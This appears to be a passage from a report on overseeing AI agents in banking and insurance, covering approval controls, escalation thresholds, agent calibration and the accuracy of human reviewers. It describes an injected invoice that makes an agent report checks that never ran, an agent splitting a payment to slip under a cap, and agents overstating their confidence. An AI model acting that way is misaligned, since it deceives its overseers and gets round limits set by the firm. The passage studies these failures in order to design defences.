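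A valid identity and mandate can also become invalid during a task. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* points out that a person who loses authority stops working, while an agent may carry on. If the importer's finance director sets up 30 payments on Friday and the company dismisses him that evening, the agent could still send them on Monday. The checkpoint should therefore verify the mandate immediately before each payment, not only when the agent starts the job.

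#### Who may approve, and what exactly?

Finance departments have long used separation of duties, so no single person controls a whole transaction. The employee who adds a supplier can't also approve its invoices and release the money, so fraud normally takes at least two people. An agent with all three permissions removes that protection. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes an emerging rule that nobody should be able to request, approve and execute the same payment.

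Dividing the work among several agents may protect against fraud less than it appears to. If the requesting agent and the approving agent run on the same model, a forged invoice that gets past one could well get past the other. It is safer to give at least one step to a person or to a fixed program that checks the invoice against independent records.

An approval also has to apply to one specific transaction. Suppose an employee approves the £180 refund from the disputed card payment, and the agent stores only a "yes" in its notes. An error, or a malicious message the agent reads later, could then cause it to send £1,800 or pay a different account. Some finance chiefs are therefore moving approval outside the agent and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account.

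The bank can store the refund details with the employee's approval in a system that the agent can't edit. The payment system then compares the agent's request with those details and rejects the request if anything differs. The approval should also expire after a short time, and it should work only once so that the agent can't send the same refund twice.

This protects the payment only after the employee has approved it. If the agent's misleading summary leads her to approve the wrong refund, the system will still pay it.

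### What compliance staff do

Banks often divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The business unit that runs the agent is the first line, risk and compliance staff are the second, and internal audit is the third. IBM (2026), which sells AI systems to banks, argues that each line needs explicit responsibility for controlling agents now that agents act as well as advise. As a result, much of the compliance staff's work shifts from judging individual cases to deciding how the system will judge them.

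The first task is to write rules that a computer can test. A bank's policy might require staff to "take extra care when a supplier changes its bank details". An experienced employee knows roughly what that means, but a payment system can't apply it, so compliance has to turn it into a rule such as "if the account number differs from the one on file, hold the payment until an employee has confirmed the change by phoning the number on file". Someone must also decide who makes the call, how quickly, and what happens if the supplier doesn't answer.

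Engineers can write the code for a new rule, but compliance should check that it does what the policy intended. One way is to run the rule on last year's payments before it goes live. If it would have stopped 3,000 legitimate payments and missed most of the known frauds, it needs more work.

Compliance is also responsible for exceptions, although it need not handle each one itself. It decides which employees may resolve them, what evidence they need and when they must refuse. Recurring exceptions are a reason to review the rule. For example, if hundreds of payments a month stop because one supplier writes its name in two ways, the bank should correct its supplier records so that staff don't have to approve those payments.

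Compliance also has a duty to challenge the business. The team that runs the payment agent will usually want fewer escalations, since each one takes time and annoys a customer. It may ask to raise the limit from S$50,000 to S$100,000 because the agent has made no serious mistakes. Compliance should ask how many payments above S$50,000 the agent has proposed, since a clean record on small invoices is weak evidence about large ones. It also needs the power to refuse, or its involvement will be a formality.

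Auditing works best when the auditors didn't write the rules. They can check payments without relying on the agent's report of what it did. One test is to pick some payments from the bank's ledger and look for the matching entries in the audit log. A payment without an entry has bypassed the checkpoint. Another is to pick refused payments from the log and confirm that no money went out.

Compliance teams have also begun to use agents themselves. The Singaporean bank DBS uses AI models and agents in its legal and compliance department for tasks such as drafting suspicious transaction reports, according to The Business Times' *新加坡金融管理局 (金管局) 携手金融业者为人工智能代理制定安全保障措施*. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* describes a tool at OCBC that reads documents about the source of a client's wealth and drafts a memo. Staff review the tool's work at critical points, and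 designated reviewers validate the result.

The payments company Stripe divides its compliance reviews into small tasks, with agents gathering the information and people making the final decision. Amazon Web Services, which hosts the agents, says this cut handling time by 26%, according to *放慢脚步，加快速度*, an article The Business Times produced with partners. The figure comes from a supplier and doesn't measure the quality of the decisions. Using agents in compliance also complicates the three lines of defence, because a compliance team that runs its own agents needs someone outside the team to challenge them.

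### Where runtime checks fall short

A rule can stop only the kinds of action its writers thought of. Suppose the furniture importer receives an invoice for S$90,000, which is above its S$50,000 cap. The agent might pay it in two parts of S$45,000, because that completes the task and each part is within the mandate. If the controls check each payment separately, both will pass. To catch this, someone would need to have written a limit on the total paid per invoice.

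SAFR's factor for unusual actions is meant to help with cases that no specific rule covers. But it needs a record of normal behaviour for comparison, and a new agent or customer has little history. The bank can reduce the risk by escalating anything that matches no rule, though this gives staff more work in the first months.

The checkpoint also covers only the actions that the firm sends through it. A bank might check every payment but not the messages that its agent sends. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that she has no right to dispute the £180, she may give up, and the system will have no proposed payment to check.

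Some duties are hard to turn into rules. A firm can easily test whether it answered a complaint within eight weeks, but not whether it treated the customer fairly. Fairness may depend on what the customer understood, whether she was ill or bereaved, and how the firm treated others in the same position. Checking one action at a time also won't reveal whether a bank refuses refunds more often to customers who write in poor English.

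Firms can check compliance with such duties indirectly. An insurer could have a person review every proposed refusal that affects a customer recorded as vulnerable, and compliance could compare refusal rates across customer groups each month. The first method misses vulnerable customers the insurer hasn't identified. The second can reveal unfair treatment only after it has happened, so some review at the end of the process is still needed. Another language model could judge the fairness of each decision, but it might make the same mistakes as the agent.

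The audit log can show quite reliably why the checkpoint permitted a payment, at least when it used fixed rules, because anyone can apply those rules again. The log is much less reliable on why the agent proposed the payment, because the agent supplies that part of the record.

Boksic reports that the SAFR paper itself recognises this problem. An attacker could hide instructions in an invoice that make the agent report an entirely consistent-looking series of checks that never took place. An independent record of the agent's requests would show that it never opened the purchase order. But if the agent did open the purchase order, the record wouldn't show whether the order influenced the decision.

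The bank can check whether the purchase order was the agent's reason for proposing the payment by running the case again in a test system with the purchase order removed. If the agent still proposes the payment in most runs, the purchase order probably wasn't the reason, even if the log lists it as one. For a routine supplier payment, it may be enough to know that the rules permitted it. But when an insurer refuses a claim, the customer will want to know the actual reason, which the log may not contain.

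## How does a system decide which cases go to a person?

A bank that lets its agent refund disputed payments must still decide which refunds an employee should review before they are paid. Singapore's SAFR framework lists factors to weigh, such as the amount at stake, but leaves the thresholds to each firm. Firms usually start with a list of triggers, which are conditions that send a case to a person. They can then set some of the thresholds by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of the errors it would prevent.

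### Common triggers

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The customer mentions a call from "the security team" | Any situation that the rule's writers did not foresee |
| Value | A refund above £500 | One large payment split into several small ones |
| Irreversibility | A transfer to an account at another bank | A card block that looks easy to undo but strands a traveller |
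| Low confidence | The agent gives its own classification a 60% chance of being right | Mistakes that the agent makes with high stated confidence |
| Customer distress | The customer writes that she can't pay for food | Customers who hide their distress or write very little |
| Customer's request | "Can I talk to somebody?" | Customers who don't know that they may ask |

Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, proposes in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks use four criteria to decide which cases go to a person. These are customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. A suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty may need human judgement under these criteria, while assembling documents within tight permissions may not.

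A system needs separate triggers for customer distress and for requests to speak to a person, because neither shows up in the action the agent proposes. A £40 refund to a customer who says she can't feed her children is small and probably correct, but a bank would still want someone to call her. A request for a person can also be evidence of an error, since the customer may have noticed that the agent misunderstood her.

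Every trigger adds to the escalation rate, the share of cases that agents pass to people. If four teams each add a trigger that catches a different 3% of cases, the bank's staff must review 12% of cases, even though nobody chose that total.

### Weighing a review against an error

For a single case, let p be the probability that the agent's decision is wrong and r the probability that the reviewer's decision is wrong. Let c be the cost of a review and L the loss that an error causes. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is pL. If a person decides instead, the firm pays for the review and still bears the risk of the reviewer's mistake, so the expected cost is c + rL. Escalating is cheaper when pL > c + rL, and dividing by L gives

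escalate when p > r + c/L

Suppose reviewers get 2% of cases wrong and each review takes 12 minutes. If a reviewer's time costs the bank £40 an hour, c is £8.

| Loss from an error (L) | Review cost as a share of the loss (c/L) | Escalate when the agent's error probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 8% | 10% |
| £180 | 4.44% | 6.44% |
| £1,000 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| £10,000 | 0.08% | 2.08% |

The threshold depends mostly on the cost of the review when the possible loss is small, and on the reviewer's accuracy when it is large. Halving the review cost from £8 to £4 would lower the threshold from 10% to 6% for a £100 loss, but only from 2.08% to 2.04% for a £10,000 loss. Halving the reviewers' error rate instead would lower the £10,000 threshold to 1.08%. At £8 per review, a review is never worth its cost if an error would cost less than about £8.16.

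The rule sometimes contradicts a simple value limit. If the agent has a 1% chance of being wrong about a £10,000 transfer, the expected loss without a review is £100. A review would raise the expected cost to £208, made up of £8 for the review and a £200 expected loss, because the reviewer is less accurate than the agent and has a 2% chance of being wrong.

That result assumes that the reviewer decides the case afresh, but many employees check a proposal the agent has already made. If they caught 80% of its errors and never overturned a correct proposal, the £10,000 transfer should go to them whenever p exceeded 0.1%. The right value of r therefore depends heavily on how people review, and the evidence on that is mixed and needs separate treatment.

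L is usually the hardest quantity to estimate. It should include the customer's loss, the cost of handling a complaint and any compensation, and it can depend on which way the error goes. A bank that wrongly refunds £180 loses £180, but if it wrongly refuses the refund, the customer loses the money and the bank may lose nothing unless she complains. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore send too few refusals to people.

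Published versions of the rule make different assumptions about the reviewer. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), the agent acts when its probability of being right is at least 1 − c/L, which is the same rule with a reviewer who never errs. For a loss of £10,000, the agent would have to be 99.92% sure, compared with 97.92% if the reviewer errs 2% of the time. The paper also offers a way to test whether an agent follows a threshold. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the agent should switch from mostly escalating to mostly acting at an accuracy of 90%.

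*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a rule for when a junior AI agent should escalate to a senior one, taking into account the work still to be done. At the last step, the threshold is the same as the one above. Earlier on, escalating also saves the cost of the junior agent's remaining steps, so the system should escalate more readily. If those steps would cost £2 and an error £100, the threshold falls from 10% to 8%. This version of the rule compares escalating now only with finishing the job. It leaves out looking up one more record and then deciding, which is often the sensible option in a bank.

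### Learning from reviewers' mistakes

A single average for r hides large differences between cases. A fraud investigator may rarely misjudge a phone scam but often misjudge a dispute over a hotel deposit. Learning-to-defer methods use past decisions to predict, for each case, whether the model or the person is more likely to be right.

The older approach, rejection learning, goes back to work by the engineer C. K. Chow in 1970. The model declines to decide when its confidence falls below a cut-off, regardless of who decides instead. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected in *Predict Responsibly* that this approach ignores how well the person performs. For example, if the model has a 15% chance of getting a case wrong, passing it to someone who gets 30% of such cases wrong makes an error more likely.

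Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a "rejector", which decides whether to use that prediction or ask the expert. When every error costs the same and asking is free, the best rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. The method can also include a cost for asking, and the cost rule then applies again. They tested it on images, offensive language and chest X-rays, partly with simulated experts, so the results don't show how well it would work on bank cases.

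Training the two functions together lets the classifier specialise. Suppose a simple model can't separate valid from invalid claims across all of an insurer's business, but experts are excellent at judging storm damage. The storm claims can then go to the experts, and the model can learn to classify the rest well.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) argues that this approach is unsuitable for real operations. If the storm experts are away, the model has to decide the same claims it never learned to handle. This is a strong objection for an insurer, because those experts are busiest when there is a large storm. On the theoretical side, *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several well-known training objectives can miss an error-free combination of model and experts even when one exists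 among the models they search.

All of these methods require data on when reviewers were wrong, which a bank's ordinary records seldom contain. The records show that an employee refused a claim, but a wrongful refusal looks the same as a correct one unless the customer challenges it. They also cover only the cases that reached a person, which may be harder than the rest.

The bank can fill this gap by sending a random sample of cases to reviewers and having a second expert establish the correct answer. The sample needs to be large. If reviewers make 10 errors in 500 cases, the estimated error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. At a loss of £10,000, the escalation threshold could therefore be anywhere from roughly 1.1% to 3.7%.

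### How far can a firm trust an agent's confidence?

The cost rule also needs p, and the simplest way to get it is to ask the agent how confident it is. This works only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the refund decisions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct.

Most of the recent evidence, all from outside finance, shows that agents overestimate their chances of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for a probability of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task, with less information, tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made by reviewing the finished work, though the difference was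 not always significant. Telling the model to look for bugs produced the estimates that best matched actual success rates.

A language model's stated confidence may be unreliable because it is itself generated text. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a model learns from its training text how people talk when they feel sure, but not how accurate such talk usually is. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that an agent that has already chosen an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it.

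*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that evidence-gathering tools such as web search systematically made agents overconfident, because search results are noisy. A bank agent that looks up an unfamiliar merchant online may therefore become more confident in its answer without becoming more accurate.

The scores are still useful for ranking cases. In the *Uncertainty Decomposition* experiments, all three methods of eliciting confidence produced scores that were too high but still helped to tell likely successes from likely failures. A firm can escalate the lowest-scoring cases without treating any score as a probability. It has to correct the scores against known outcomes before it can apply the cost rule.

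Suppose a bank checks 1,000 past refunds on which its agent was 95% confident and finds that 880 were correct. The chance of error, p, is then 12% for such refunds, not the 5% implied by the agent's confidence. For a loss of £100, the threshold is 10%, so a system using the 5% figure would let the agent act alone, while one using the measured 12% would send the refund to a person.

More refined corrections include temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's scores by a single factor that developers choose using cases with known answers. Conformal methods return a set of possible answers that contains the correct one a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. If the set contains both "fraud" and "legitimate", the model can't settle the case, and a person should probably look at it. Either correction can fail when conditions change, for example after a model update or when criminals adopt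 a new trick.

A firm can also train a separate model to predict when the language model is wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation, using the language model's stated confidence as one of several signals. It then compares the cost of missed errors with the cost of review, which it measures from the time reviewers took. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every escalated error, so it probably overstates the benefit of escalation.

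Training the agent to predict its own failures also shows some promise. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents for confidence that matched the eventual outcome. The agents became better at recognising early which tasks they would fail, and they did not become less successful at the tasks. They did not clearly improve at recognising which attempt at a given task would fail, which is closer to what a bank needs when an agent that usually handles refunds well is about to mishandle one. The successful tests used fairly small models in text-based simulated environments. Results in a simulated online shop, the setting most like customer service, were inconclusive.

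Calibration is weakest where errors cost most, because the bank has few past outcomes to check it against. For a £10,000 transfer, the bank has to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 3% one. In 100 past transfers, that is the difference between one error and three, which could easily be chance. A fixed limit is therefore safer than a confidence threshold for large or irreversible actions. Confidence thresholds work better for small, frequent cases, where the bank soon has thousands of outcomes.

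### When there are more cases than reviewers

The cost rule considers one case at a time, so it can send staff more cases than they have time to review. If a bank handles 10,000 cases a day and sends 5% of them to people for 12 minutes each, the 500 reviews take 100 hours. Seventeen reviewers with 6.5 productive hours each have 110.5 hours, which is just enough.

If the escalation rate rises to 8%, the work grows to 160 hours a day. The reviewers can finish about 552 of the 800 daily cases, so the backlog grows by about 248 cases a day. After a five-day week, more than 1,200 customers are waiting. Even if the rate then returns to 5%, the team can clear only about 52 backlogged cases a day and needs nearly five working weeks to catch up. Keeping pace with an 8% rate would take 25 reviewers.

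When reviewers don't have time for every case, the bank should rank cases by the expected saving from a review, (p − r)L − c, and work down the list. With the earlier figures, reviewing a £10,000 transfer with a 3% chance of error saves £92 on average, while reviewing a £180 refund with a 20% chance of error saves £24.40. If the bank put the least certain case first, it would wrongly review the refund before the transfer.

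Reviewers' time is also a large part of the cost. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of an AI agent doing customer service in banking. Tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge, often make up only 20% to 25%. At those shares, halving the price of tokens would save at most an eighth of the variable cost, while halving the oversight would save more than a third.

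For customer onboarding, McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs. At 10,000 cases a day and 12 minutes each, that would take 31 to 62 reviewers. McKinsey gives no sample or method for these estimates, so they are best treated as a consultancy's experience with its clients. A business unit would want a lower escalation rate because it needs fewer reviewers. Its budget shows every review but not the missed escalations, which are cases that the agent completed alone and should have passed to a person.

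Pan argues that banks need evidence on where human intervention catches material problems and where it only adds delay. One measure is the cost per changed decision. If a trigger sends 100 cases to reviewers at £8 each and they change one decision, that change costs £800. This is worth paying to release a wrongly blocked house purchase, but not to correct a £40 refund. Pan adds that a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability even when people rarely intervene.

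In two studies of fraud detection, the method for routing cases accounts for the limit on reviewers' time. The cases come from scoring models rather than AI agents, but a bank faces much the same problem when it assigns an agent's cases.

#### Feedzai's fraud analysts

Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, divide the task into three parts. One model estimates the probability that an application for a bank account is fraudulent. Another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that application correctly. An optimiser then assigns a whole batch of cases, such as a day's alerts, to maximise the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding any analyst's quota.

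Earlier methods for dividing cases among several experts generally needed every expert to judge every training case, which no bank would pay for. Feedzai's version needs only one analyst's decision per case, which an ordinary review queue produces. The firm can also change the quotas each day without retraining the models.

The team tested the method on a public dataset of one million synthetic account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. The nine analysts were also synthetic, with error rates that depended on the details of each application. The team ran six scenarios, varying the number of alerts and the relative cost of the two errors. In the central case, turning away a legitimate applicant cost 5.7% as much as accepting a fraudster.

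On average, Feedzai's method cut the cost of errors by 8.4%. In the central scenario with fewer alerts, the cost per 100 alerts was 4.58 when the model decided alone, where one unit is the cost of accepting one fraudster. Assigning cases at random among the analysts and the model lowered it to 4.0, an earlier learning-to-defer method to 3.63, and Feedzai's method to 3.4. About half of the improvement over the model alone came from involving the analysts at random, and the rest came from choosing who got which case. In one of the six scenarios, Feedzai's method did no better than random assignment.

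In these tests, the model and each of the nine analysts had to take about a tenth of the alerts, so the results bear on which person should receive a case, not on how many cases people should see. Alves and colleagues also warn that if the system gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, her measured accuracy will fall, and her manager may conclude that she has got worse. They suggest giving everyone some random cases too, which would also keep the estimates of analysts' errors up to date.

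#### Fraud checks on rural payments in Nigeria

Millions of Nigerians without bank accounts deposit and withdraw cash at local shops with payment terminals. Rural shops often have poor mobile connections, so payments time out and the shopkeeper tries again. A fraud model can misclassify these repeated attempts as an attack. *Neutralizing Structural Inequality in the Nigerian FinTech Sector* (Said, 2026) proposes routing that accounts for this.

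The model handles routine payments alone. If the data look noisy in a way a bad connection would explain, the system asks for a one-time code or a biometric check, then passes the payment to an analyst if doubt remains. Blacklisted and new accounts go to a senior supervisor. Because Said assumes that a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a review, he sets the model's confidence threshold at 90%. The formula, like the one in *Act or Escalate?*, leaves out the reviewer's errors.

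The analyst can take at most 15% of payments and the supervisor 2%. As the analyst's queue fills, the system adds a growing amount to the model's confidence before comparing it with the threshold. If it adds five points, the model can act alone at 85%. Economists call this amount a shadow price because it represents the value of the reviewer's scarce time. Rural payments are exempt from this adjustment, so a busy day doesn't send them back to the model, which misreads them. The analyst also gets a random 5% of urban payments so she stays in practice with ordinary cases.

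Said tested the design on 100,000 simulated mobile-money payments, with a quarter of them held back for the final test.

| Measure | Model alone | With analyst and supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 97.19% | 99.07% |
| Frauds caught | 66.39% | 91.18% |
| Correct decisions on rural payments | 78.52% | 96.30% |
| Average wait, rural | None | 15 minutes |
| Average wait, urban | None | 2.6 minutes |

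Reviewers handled 7.2% of the payments. In the test set of 25,000, their 1,792 reviews led to about 470 more correct decisions, or roughly one for every four reviews. The rate would probably be lower in practice, because Said raised the share of fraud in the data to 8.21%. He also used models in place of human reviewers and assumed that the analyst was very accurate on rural payments. The experiment therefore shows how much such an analyst would contribute, but it doesn't test whether real analysts are that accurate.

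More troubling, the system refuses the payment if the supervisor has no time left. Said describes this mainly as a rule for blacklisted accounts, but his description of the routing also applies it to new ones. A new customer could then have a legitimate payment refused because the supervisor was busy. If the firm can hold the payment for a few hours, that seems a better default.

### Stricter checks before a person

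Some difficult cases may not need a person. Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, send them to a more careful version of the same agent. Their evidence comes from retail and airline service, but banks receive similar requests for refunds, cancellations and changes to several linked records.

After each customer message, a router reads the conversation and labels it simple or complex. The router is the same language model without access to tools. A request is complex if its parts affect each other, as in "exchange it if you have the blue one, otherwise refund me". Length alone doesn't make it complex. In unclear cases, the retail router defaults to "complex", while the airline router defaults to "simple" because travellers often mention several flights but want only one change.

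Once the router labels a conversation complex, the conversation stays on the stricter path. The agent can ask the customer about conflicting instructions. Before changing any record, it checks again whether the record and amount are right and whether the action would block something else the customer wants. For example, cancelling an order first may make it impossible to change its delivery address.

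Chen and colleagues used 114 retail tasks with simulated customers. A language model identified 61 tasks with conflicts of this kind from the standard agent's transcripts. The team then ran every task four times with routing and four times without, and counted a task as passed if at least three of the four runs succeeded. The last column is the total minus the 61 conflicted tasks.

| Simulated customer and agent | All 114 tasks | 61 conflicted tasks | Other 53 tasks |
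|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.5 | 67 → 74 | 37 → 45 | 30 → 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 and ChatGPT 5.5 | 96 → 89 | 48 → 53 | 48 → 36 |
| Gemini 3.5 and Gemini 3.5 | 89 → 93 | 41 → 45 | 48 → 48 |

Routing improved results on the conflicted tasks in all three set-ups. But with ChatGPT 5.5, overall results got worse because passes on the other tasks fell from 48 to 36. Chen and colleagues suggest that routine tasks dilute the benefit of stricter control. That could explain a smaller gain, but not 12 fewer passes. Either the router interfered with routine requests in that set-up, or results vary so much between runs that the smaller gains are also doubtful.

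In the first set-up, which the team examined most closely, the router sent only conflicted tasks to the stricter path. It sent 21 of the 61 conflicted tasks there at least once, in 29 runs altogether, and left the other 40 on the standard path every time. A bank that used a similar router to choose cases for people would send few cases to staff and miss many that should have been escalated.

Most of the conflicts the router caught did not show in the customer's first message. They appeared when the agent opened a record, an item turned out to be unavailable, or the customer changed her mind. A bank that classifies a dispute only at the start would miss the same kind of change. If the customer with the £180 payment mentions the call from "the security team" in her fourth message, the system has to reconsider the route before it issues the refund.

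## Do human reviewers catch what agents get wrong?

Human reviewers catch some of the errors automated systems make, but experiments give a bank little reason to assume they catch most of them. Every threshold for escalating a case to a reviewer depends on how well reviewers catch errors.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an employee has to approve the £180 refund for the disputed card payment. Her review can add something only if she has information that the agent lacked or left out of its summary, such as details from the customer's original messages or a phone call with the customer.

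She also needs time to use that information, the authority to refuse the refund without asking the team that runs the agent, and a reason to disagree. If approving takes one click, while refusing requires a written explanation and makes her miss her daily target, she will probably approve the doubtful cases. The Financial Stability Board similarly calls oversight meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

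Even a reviewer with all of this may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject recommendations they would have done better to follow.

Reviewers sometimes correct bad advice. An article in The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's mistakes. It also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had used it for several rounds. The child welfare experts may have done better because they had information about the families that the algorithm lacked.

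### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran an experiment in which bank staff acted as reviewers. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which had three stages.

First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as job and loan applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and their score represented job performance. They also received a loan of 100 units of play money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 units, and chose how much to return to the lender.

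The team then trained scoring models, not AI agents, to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving out gender and nationality lowered the accuracy of the lending model from 91.7% to 84.5%.

In the last stage, 705 banking professionals and 706 human resources professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone, while others saw a grade from one of the models, with a breakdown by characteristic. The team told those given the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each participant's pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

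| Group | Participants | Choices between women and men | Choices between Germans and Italians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | 474 | Favoured neither | Still favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Participants chose between two applicants, so random choices would have matched the advice about half the time. The advice therefore had only a weak influence, but it was enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men.

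Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model, but those with an AI earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The participants gave up most of the benefit of the models' predictions, and their choices still reflected some of the generic model's bias.

The experiment was a hard test for the reviewers because they saw only the facts that the generic model used. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said that people were better at judging an applicant's particular situation and less tangible qualities, but the experiment gave the reviewers little chance to do this. A loan officer who can phone an applicant about an unexplained gap in her income might add more. The reviewers also had little money at stake, as the bankers earned an average of €4.40 and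 the recruiters €6.

The interviews also showed that participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They asked for more guidance on when to override a recommendation. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers this guidance, as well as data on their own performance and possible biases.

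### When a person makes a good system worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of earlier research. It combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone. MIT Sloan reports that Malone had expected many people to assume the opposite, and that he called the result "statistically significantly worse".

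Results varied by task. Combinations of people and AI often fell short in making decisions but showed more promise in creating content, according to a press release from MIT Sloan (2024). They also did better where people alone outperformed the AI. Where the AI was better, giving people the final say tended to lower accuracy. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone did worse.

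A reviewer can lower accuracy by overruling correct decisions. Suppose an agent makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 95 right. If a reviewer overrules 10 of them at random, she will on average correct 0.5 errors and reverse 9.5 correct decisions, so accuracy falls to 86%. Overruling yes-or-no decisions raises accuracy only if more than half of the overruled decisions were wrong, which is harder to achieve when the agent makes fewer errors.

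The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, so they predate today's agents. They are a reason not to assume that a person always improves the result, but they don't provide an estimate of how a fraud team would perform in 2026. The newer fraud-routing studies by Feedzai's researchers and by Said don't either, because both used simulated reviewers.

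### Cigna's claim refusals

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum gave a rare look at daily human review when they reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), software used by the American health insurer Cigna. The software compares each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If they don't match, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors for refusal. PxDx is an older kind of software than AI agents, but the doctors had the same role as an employee who approves an agent's proposals.

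Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign off 50 refusals, and former employees said that doctors did not open the patients' files. Doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases.

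One of the refusals was for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would normally require a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

Cigna called the reporting misleading and full of errors. According to the company, PxDx is simple code-matching software with no AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna says that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and that doctors review the mismatches and have no incentive to refuse claims. Patients have already received their treatment, a doctor's office can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and most patients pay nothing extra after a refusal.

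Several of these points are compatible with the reporting. If 94% of claims also passed in those two months, 300,000 refusals would mean that the software had checked about five million claims. But the share of claims paid does not show whether the refusals were correct. Whether the software counts as AI also matters little to the quality of review. The doctor added only a signature if a code mismatch was enough to refuse a claim, and 1.2 seconds was too short for medical judgement if the decision needed it.

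The costs help explain the design. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the claims were worth. An insurer in that position can pay or refuse small claims without reviewing them. Cigna had been paying every claim for a certain nerve test. It added the test to PxDx after estimating in 2014 that doing so would produce 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal.

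Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so few could be expected to expose mistakes. ProPublica later quoted a congressional letter citing an overturn rate of about 80% for certain denials. The letter presents this figure only as a possible guide to Cigna's commercial plans, and patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

The courts have not resolved the dispute. The plaintiffs in a proposed class action say that Cigna's doctors refused thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review", according to the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed some claims and let others proceed. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026)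 filed in August.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Firms often judge their reviewers by the override rate, the share of an agent's proposals that people change or reject. A low rate may mean the agent is good, or that the reviewers aren't paying attention. In the following invented example, three teams each review 10,000 refund proposals and override 160 of them, a rate of 1.6%.

| Team | Agent's errors | Errors caught | Correct proposals overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
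|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, attentive reviewers | 200 | 160 | 0 | 40 |
| Poor agent, inattentive reviewers | 1,000 | 160 | 0 | 840 |
| Good agent, reviewers with poor judgement | 200 | 40 | 120 | 280 |

The team with poor judgement ends up with more wrong decisions than the agent would have made alone. All three teams would look the same on a dashboard that shows only the override rate. To tell them apart, the bank needs to know how many errors the agent made, what share of them the reviewers caught, and how often the reviewers overturned a correct proposal.

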